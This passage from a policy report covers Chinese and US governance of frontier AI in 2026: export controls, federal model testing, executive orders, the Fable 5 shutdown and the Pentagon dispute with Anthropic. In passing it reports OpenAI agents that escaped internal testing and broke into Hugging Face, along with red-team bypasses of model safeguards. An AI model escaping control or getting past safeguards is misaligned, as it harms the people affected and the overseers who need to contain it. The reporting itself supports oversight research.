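The case is good evidence of Beijing's power. Beijing could still act against Manus after the company moved to Singapore, and Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, could not simply close the deal and carry on. The authorities acted over who would own the technology, so the case is weak evidence that they were paying attention to catastrophic risk. They did not need to test what Manus's agents could do, and selling the company to Tencent would not make those agents safer.

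Under the October rule, officials would probably learn of a similar deal before it closed, so they could avoid the harder task of undoing a completed purchase.

### Safety or industrial policy?

The ministries say they want to prevent "loss of control" and the improper spread of technology. In an export rule, "loss of control" could easily mean the state losing control of Chinese technology rather than people losing control of an AI system. State media mostly stress the protection of core technologies. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official position that the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country. A consultant in Beijing told Reuters that the approach would keep research and intellectual property in China while companies sell access abroad.

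The details of the rules mostly fit that commercial interpretation. The large-model tests measure size, computing power and rank, but not whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A small model trained specifically for virology could fall below all three thresholds. The rules would also do nothing about misuse inside China.

The malware provisions are the clearest exception, since the draft justifies them by citing the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems. Not restricting access through a developer's servers is also defensible on safety grounds, because the developer can still monitor its customers and cut them off. But a government mainly worried about catastrophe would be strictest about publishing weights, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse, and the draft is lenient or at best unclear about that.

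So Beijing does not yet routinely control the release of China's most capable models, though it could probably stop a particular one. Under the strict reading of the draft, companies would need a licence from the commerce ministry before publishing such models. The ministry would still need someone to tell it which models are too dangerous to publish, and in June the Asia Society analysts found that China had no body clearly empowered to do so.

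## US executive orders and federal testing of frontier models

China's commerce ministry may soon license exports of powerful AI models, but it has no experts to tell it which ones are dangerous. The US government has the experts but little power over the companies. Its specialists have tested models from the leading American developers since 2024, often before release. For almost fifteen months, the president also required those developers to report on their most powerful systems. Donald Trump ended that requirement on his first day back in office, and federal testing has depended on the companies' cooperation since then.

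### The 2023 reporting duty

An executive order can bind private companies only through a power that Congress has already granted. President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act for *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which he issued on 30 October 2023. The Act, a Korean War law, lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defence.

The duty applied to any company that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A data centre with 25,000 Nvidia H100s, the chips developers were buying at the time, would need nearly four months to reach that threshold if each chip did about 400 trillion useful calculations a second. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, then the best-known frontier model, was only about a fifth of the threshold, so Biden was mainly targeting models that didn't exist yet. China's ministries put the same 10²⁶ figure in their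 draft export controls of October 2026, after the order had ended.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. A small model of that kind might help design a pathogen even without other capabilities.

A company above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department how it was protecting the training run from theft, who held the model's weights and what its own safety tests had found. The test results named in the order covered both misuse and loss of control. They included whether the model made biological weapons easier to get, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

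But the order only required companies to report. A company that had never tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons could truthfully answer that it had no results, and the Commerce Department had no power under the order to stop a release. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

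### Revocation and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government could no longer require developers to share their test results, though they could still do so voluntarily. Three days later, Trump ordered his advisers to write a plan for American dominance in AI.

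The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Most of its roughly 90 recommendations were about building AI faster, with fewer rules, more data centres and more exports of American technology. It also contained more on catastrophic risk than the administration's speeches would suggest. The White House warned that powerful models might soon pose new national security risks through cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for those risks, and called for research into controlling AI systems and stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA.

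The screening proposal is good because it doesn't depend on AI companies. Someone who gets a virus design from a chatbot still has to obtain the genetic material, and a supplier that checks its orders can refuse to provide it. However, the plan only made recommendations to agencies, and AI developers could still skip a test or ignore its result.

### The Commerce Department's testers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. When the department announced the institute's leadership team, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, spoke of writing safety guidelines and working "in lockstep with our allies".

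Axios (2025) reported in February that the new administration was targeting the institute in mass firings of probationary employees, who have fewer job protections. Most of the institute's staff were on probation. By March they had escaped the cuts, thanks to their expertise and support from Congress and the technology industry, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, removed "safety" from the institute's name and told the renamed centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

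CAISI's access to unreleased models depends on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to match Trump's policies.

Under the May agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its release, and the developer may supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). A model that refuses to discuss viruses may still be able to explain how to grow them, so testers need to find out what a thief or a determined user could get from it without the refusals.

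CAISI has no power over AI companies, but its testing has sometimes changed what they do. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who exploited them could take over the computer in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day. This was an easy case because the holes put OpenAI's own customers at risk, which gave it a strong commercial reason to fix them. It would be harder to get a company to act voluntarily on a finding that called for a six-month delay.

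Much of CAISI's published work is about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. In 2026 it published reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. These measurements are useful, but they also help to promote American products, so they are little evidence of whether CAISI would publish an embarrassing result about an American company.

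### Four days in April

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which was fighting the administration over other matters.

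Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder version, in which Burns was still going through onboarding when the department settled on someone else. In both accounts, he was gone within days and Chris Fall replaced him. Fall resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which covered his resignation, reported that the department expected to name a new director within weeks and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. Raman was still filling in when the Associated Press reported on the centre in November.

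The White House objected to Burns over ties to one company with which it had a political quarrel, not over the reasonable general concern about hiring regulators from the industry. Rejecting people from that company worsens a lasting shortage of qualified candidates. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them have worked for one of the handful of companies that build such models.

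The centre is also short of money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The companies it tests are spending hundreds of billions on data centres and other infrastructure. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the best models and how much to tell the public. CAISI and its British counterpart still published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

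Testing can continue without publication, and some results should stay secret, since details of how a model breaks into a network would help attackers. But publication also holds both the testers and the developers accountable. Without it, if CAISI found that a new American model gave excellent advice on nerve agents and the developer released it anyway, nobody outside the government and the company would know that the developer had ignored a warning.

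### Classified nuclear tests

The Energy Department's testing of AI models for nuclear risks has been much steadier. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, under Biden, and continued under Trump.

Only a government can properly test models for knowledge of nuclear weapons, because much of that knowledge is secret by law and an AI company can't hold the information needed to check the answers. If a model described a detail of warhead design, Anthropic's staff could not tell whether it was right and would break the law by asking around. The NNSA's experts can question the model in a classified setting, judge its answers and tell the company in general terms whether there is a problem.

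In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had also built a classifier, a program that separates harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from worrying ones. It was 96 per cent accurate in early tests, and Anthropic began running it on Claude's traffic. The classifier is meant to flag someone asking how to shape a plutonium core without flagging a physics student asking how reactors work.

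This is probably the best example in either country of officials using expertise that companies lack. Unfortunately, it covers nuclear weapons, where knowledge is least likely to be the obstacle. A terrorist group with perfect instructions for a nuclear bomb would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are extremely hard to get. It would need much less to make a pandemic virus from perfect instructions, yet federal biological testing has no comparable public record.

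### How the June 2026 order works

By the spring of 2026 the administration was rethinking its dislike of safety rules. In early May officials were reportedly considering requiring companies to clear new models with the government before release. An early outline of an order gave the government 90 days with each new model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

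Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from industry leaders. On 2 June he signed a version that *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes as narrower. It appears in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026).

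The procedure goes like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning roughly how good a model is at hacking. They also set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the deadline as 1 August 2026.
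2. A developer that thinks its next model might qualify approaches the government.
3. The NSA's director decides whether the model is covered, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Some "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, may get early access too.
5. The developer releases the model when it likes.

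Every step that involves a company is voluntary. The order rules out any reading that would create "a mandatory governmental licensing" or preclearance scheme, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* credits American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

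The two orders are almost mirror images:

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Those above a published number of training calculations | Those the NSA director picks, using a secret test |
| Dangers it names for testing | Biological weapons, hacking, self-copying and others | Hacking |
| What the government gets | Reports from the company | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
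| Can the company refuse? | No | Yes |
| Can the government block a release under it? | No | No |

Trump's version is better at measuring danger, because officials who can run a model learn more than those who read a company's summary of its own tests, and a benchmark measures danger more directly than a count of calculations. However, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) observes that classification lets the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. Developers also can't know whether they have passed a secret score unless someone with clearance tells them, whereas they can work out for themselves whether they have passed 10²⁶ calculations.

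Thirty days of early access to a model can help the government defend against hacking, even without the power to block the model's release. Suppose the NSA finds in the second week that a model can break into a common type of power-station controller. The agency could tell the manufacturer, which might have time to issue a fix before the model reaches the public. Trump also ordered agencies to secure military and other national security networks within 30 days of signing the order.

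### What the order leaves out

Early warning would be much less useful for biology. If officials learned that a model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, 30 days would be too short to protect the population with vaccines and protective equipment. The useful response would be to delay the release or fix the model, but the order gives officials no power to require either. It also doesn't call for testing for this danger, since the benchmark covers hacking but not biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

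CAISI and the Energy Department can still examine those dangers under their separate agreements. But the only system that involves the NSA, a formal threshold and a set period before release addresses just one danger.

Federal testing also leaves out loss of control, and it happens too late to prevent some incidents of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had gone rogue during testing, and an official said Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A review shortly before public release could not have prevented this, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them internally.

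### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the detailed framework for these reviews by its August deadline but declined to publish it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which observers had expected to read. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

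Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August, citing people briefed on White House meetings, that the framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. The government would keep the models in high-security settings, limit which employees could use them and log every access. Officials from several agencies would take part in each review. Officials encouraged companies to send models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

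That request makes sense for measuring what the public will get. But it also means the government sees a model only after the developer has spent the money, set a launch date and perhaps told its investors, when it would be hard to persuade the developer to start again.

The framework excludes open models, for which testing before release matters most. The damage is limited at present because the most capable American models are closed. But Meta or any other developer could publish the weights of a much stronger model next year, and the framework would not cover it. China's draft export controls are at best unclear about such releases. Both governments seem to consider open models too useful to restrict.

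Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on behalf of several advocacy groups on 9 September, asked Trump to release the framework's text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret the next day. Because the benchmark, the threshold and the framework are not public, outsiders can't tell how many models the NSA has designated, or whether any company has changed a release because of what its reviewers found.

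### A "morally binding" accord

The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents pushed the White House to act more visibly. On 29 September Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them and have a board committee read the auditor's reports.

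The controls are supposed to track a model's "capabilities and alignment" and stop it from hacking into systems. Duball also notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to give their oversight staff enough power to do this. The accord therefore covers loss of control inside companies, which the June order does not.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. In November the Associated Press found that his administration still hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. The companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before. An independent audit could be a real improvement, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, and the accord lets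 the companies set the standard for passing.

The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball, while several proposals for a statutory regulator are pending in Congress.

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America ahead in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). It has four members and coordinates federal work on AI under Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*). The name follows an order Trump signed on the day of the accord. The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI has become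 CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings the industry dislikes. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre influence and money. That hope has some basis, since being left alone had brought the centre only $10 million and an acting director. But the critics have stronger evidence, because the White House had already removed one director and paused the centre's reports.

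### What the president and his officials have said

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". In August Sacks made the administration's best-known argument against such worries. He wrote that the "doomer narratives were wrong", because the leading models had stayed close to one another in ability and no company's AI had improved itself far beyond the rest. That is a fair argument against the scenario in which a single system races ahead of all the others. It doesn't address the risk of biological weapons, because having several equally capable models gives a terrorist more chances to get help.

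Vance sounded less certain in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times. When asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He doubted whether the US could risk pausing alone, which is different from thinking there is nothing to worry about.

Trump stated his position most clearly on 29 September 2026, hours before he announced the accord. Rugaber and colleagues reported that he promised to "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to outdo the industrial revolution, and that he described a race with China that has no second place. Asked about the dangers, he said that models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily and that he believed people would use them for good. When they didn't, he said, "we are going to nab them", and he mentioned the Justice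 Department, the FBI and the CIA.

Arresting people after the fact works fairly well for fraud, but it does much less about a pandemic, and it is not obvious how it would apply to an AI agent that acts without a human culprit. If models are too complex for outsiders to examine, that is a reason to pay for more examiners.

In November the White House also said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. Judged by speeches alone, Beijing still takes the danger more seriously than Washington. Xi Jinping has publicly called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to prevent loss of control of AI, and Trump has said nothing as specific.

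### Where the executive branch stands on the ladder of attention

The US executive branch does better on testing and funding, the third level of official attention, than on speeches, the lowest. Federal experts have examined unreleased models from the leading American companies, sometimes with the safeguards turned off and sometimes drawing on classified knowledge. No Chinese agency is known to do the same. Funding is poor, at least for CAISI.

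On the fourth level, binding rules, the executive branch does less than it did under Biden. His reporting requirement was weak but mandatory, and it covered biological weapons and self-copying models. Trump's orders have not replaced it. The Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 was binding, but it was an emergency action against one company rather than a rule for all AI companies.

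Federal testing is also easy to undo. Trump ended the reporting duty with one signature, and his staff took less than a week to remove the person in charge of the testers. Any developer can end its agreement with CAISI, and the next president can cancel the June order as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's. China's filing rules mostly cover the wrong dangers, but Chinese companies can be confident that they will still have to file next year. US companies can't be that sure of any federal safety test, so they might reasonably put off hiring people to prepare for one.

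## The June 2026 US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening, and the public couldn't use Fable 5 again until 1 July. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had ruled out mandatory licences in his executive order on testing frontier models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

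Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was the public version, with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

### From release to return

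| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have got round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | Officials press Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 pm, and both models are offline by 10 pm |
| 14–16 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington, without agreement |
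| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The US government had examined Fable 5 before its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US officials, UK AISI, private firms and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved the launch.

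*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico story, describes three calls on 12 June in which about half a dozen senior officials urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take the model down. He asked for more time and information and made no promise. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter followed soon after.

The government eased the controls in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed under full restrictions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that he withdrew the controls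 on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown.

### How export law reached a model on Anthropic's own servers

The Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that BIS sent such letters to Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China.

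Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

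The order applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in California shares controlled technology with a Chinese citizen in the same office, the law treats that as an export to China. The rule covers sharing with roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. An email address or a payment card would not have shown whether a programmer in Texas was American or a Canadian on a work visa. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The only safe way to comply was to block all users, including Americans.

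### The legal doubts

Brian Egan was among the first lawyers to question the order, in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. He accepted that "is informed" letters were nothing new but called this one's breadth unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world. The government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis, and Egan couldn't see why it had singled out Anthropic's models. He also thought the Commerce Department might have no option but private, one-off directives like this one unless the government was willing to consider broader AI safety rules.

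Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers check its legal grounds. They mainly doubted whether using a hosted model counts as an export. When a customer in Paris sends a question and receives an answer, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

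The Commerce Department's best reply is probably that selling access to a model does transfer some technology if a Chinese laboratory can copy some of the model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule already exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer with enough time can work back from it to the source code.

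Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority "plausible". He suggests that answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. But that argument would only justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers, which was the point the two sides disagreed about.

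The order was also much broader than the regulation behind it. The risk of Chinese military intelligence using Fable 5 is a reason to block certain users in certain countries, but it doesn't seem to justify cutting off a dentist in Canada. The Chinese ministries' draft export controls from that October are narrower, since they don't cover access to a model that stays on a Chinese server.

### Two accounts of the cause

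Officials blamed the order on Anthropic's response to the bypass. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which also cited sources who said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings. Another said officials had begged Anthropic for hours to work with them, and that export controls were "a last resort".

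People close to Anthropic described the same afternoon differently. They said the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question. It later found in tests that less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers, who tested the old and new safeguards, agreed that both were extremely strong.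 This would be stronger evidence if CAISI had published it itself. Still, the government has released no evidence that the bypass gave anyone an ability they couldn't get elsewhere.

It is harder to say who behaved worse on the day. Officials had known about the bypass for about a day and couldn't be sure how serious it was. If they had been right about it, every hour of delay would have given attackers more time. Anthropic would also have lost far less time by voluntarily pausing for two or three days than the 18 days it lost under the order. According to the senior White House official, Amodei had himself compared the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb. But no developer knows how to make a model that nobody can trick, so if one narrow bypass is enough reason to withdraw a model, no company could keep a frontier model on the market for long.

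The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. Another official told Axios that the new model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks. That reasoning would apply to any model this good at hacking, even if no one had found a bypass.

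Some observers suspected the order was revenge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but David Sacks said the two disputes were separate. The government's treatment of OpenAI gives Sacks some support, since officials also asked that company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). However, that was a request made before launch, and Anthropic received a legal order three days after its launch.

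### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for these models and future ones, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

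Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail:

- government testers get earlier access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them;
- the company quickly tells officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- it provides staff and computing power for joint security research;
- it works with the government and its competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

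Early access to the safeguards is probably the most valuable promise, because officials could look for weaknesses before the public does. But they tested Fable 5 before its launch and still learned of this bypass from Amazon, so more testing won't find every weakness.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a way to score how serious a bypass is. The draft has four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. A bypass that only gets a model to do what weaker models already do would score low on the first. If officials and Anthropic had shared such a scale in June, they could at least have argued over the same criteria. But the companies are drafting the standard that the government would use to judge them.

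### Who decided, and on what standard

Four House members, two from each party, tried to find out how the department had reached its decision. In *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), released by Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked who had evaluated the model, whether rival models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

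Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter, and Kessler said the law didn't require them to.

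So the gap between expertise and authority was narrower in this case than usual. BIS had the legal power, and it could call on specialists at CAISI and the National Security Agency. But it had no published standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous, and Anthropic couldn't have known before 9 June which result would lead to a shutdown. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the directive amounted to the mandatory preclearance that Trump's executive order had disclaimed, with even less process.

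The threat of another letter may now make companies more willing to join the voluntary reviews. Kessler told the committee that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't join. This gives Washington more influence over releases than the executive order alone does, though companies still have to guess what officials will object to.

### How far the power goes

The order is the best evidence that the US government can stop a frontier model quickly. Officials acted three days after the launch, and Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable AI companies, complied in less than five hours. The Chinese government was hardly faster with Didi. On the scale of official attention, the order counts as enforcement, the highest level. It addressed a danger that could become catastrophic, even though no binding federal rule covered that danger.

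However, the power is narrower than the shutdown made it look. Lutnick restricted access by foreigners, and Americans lost the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, the same kind of order would leave a dangerous model available to any American who wanted to use it to attack a hospital's network or, with a different model, to grow a virus.

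The directive also did not prohibit Anthropic from training a more powerful successor, and the company's American employees could have kept using both models internally. A licence requirement for customers would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from escaping internal testing that July. The order worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights on its own servers.

No court has decided whether the order was lawful. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to strike the order down. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic had good reasons to settle, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was losing business every day. A company with less to lose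 might ask a judge to suspend the next order, and the government would then have to defend its reading of export law during an emergency.

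## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision in March to designate it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon made the designation after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. The label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026). No American company had received it before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

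### Two limits on military use

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pieced the dispute together from emails and sworn statements. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means weapons that kill without a human decision.

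The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

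Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty, to make the company supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Anthropic is both too dangerous to buy from and too important to do without.

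Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March.

### What the label does to a business

Hegseth relied on two laws with similar wording, and each sent Anthropic to a different court.

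| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
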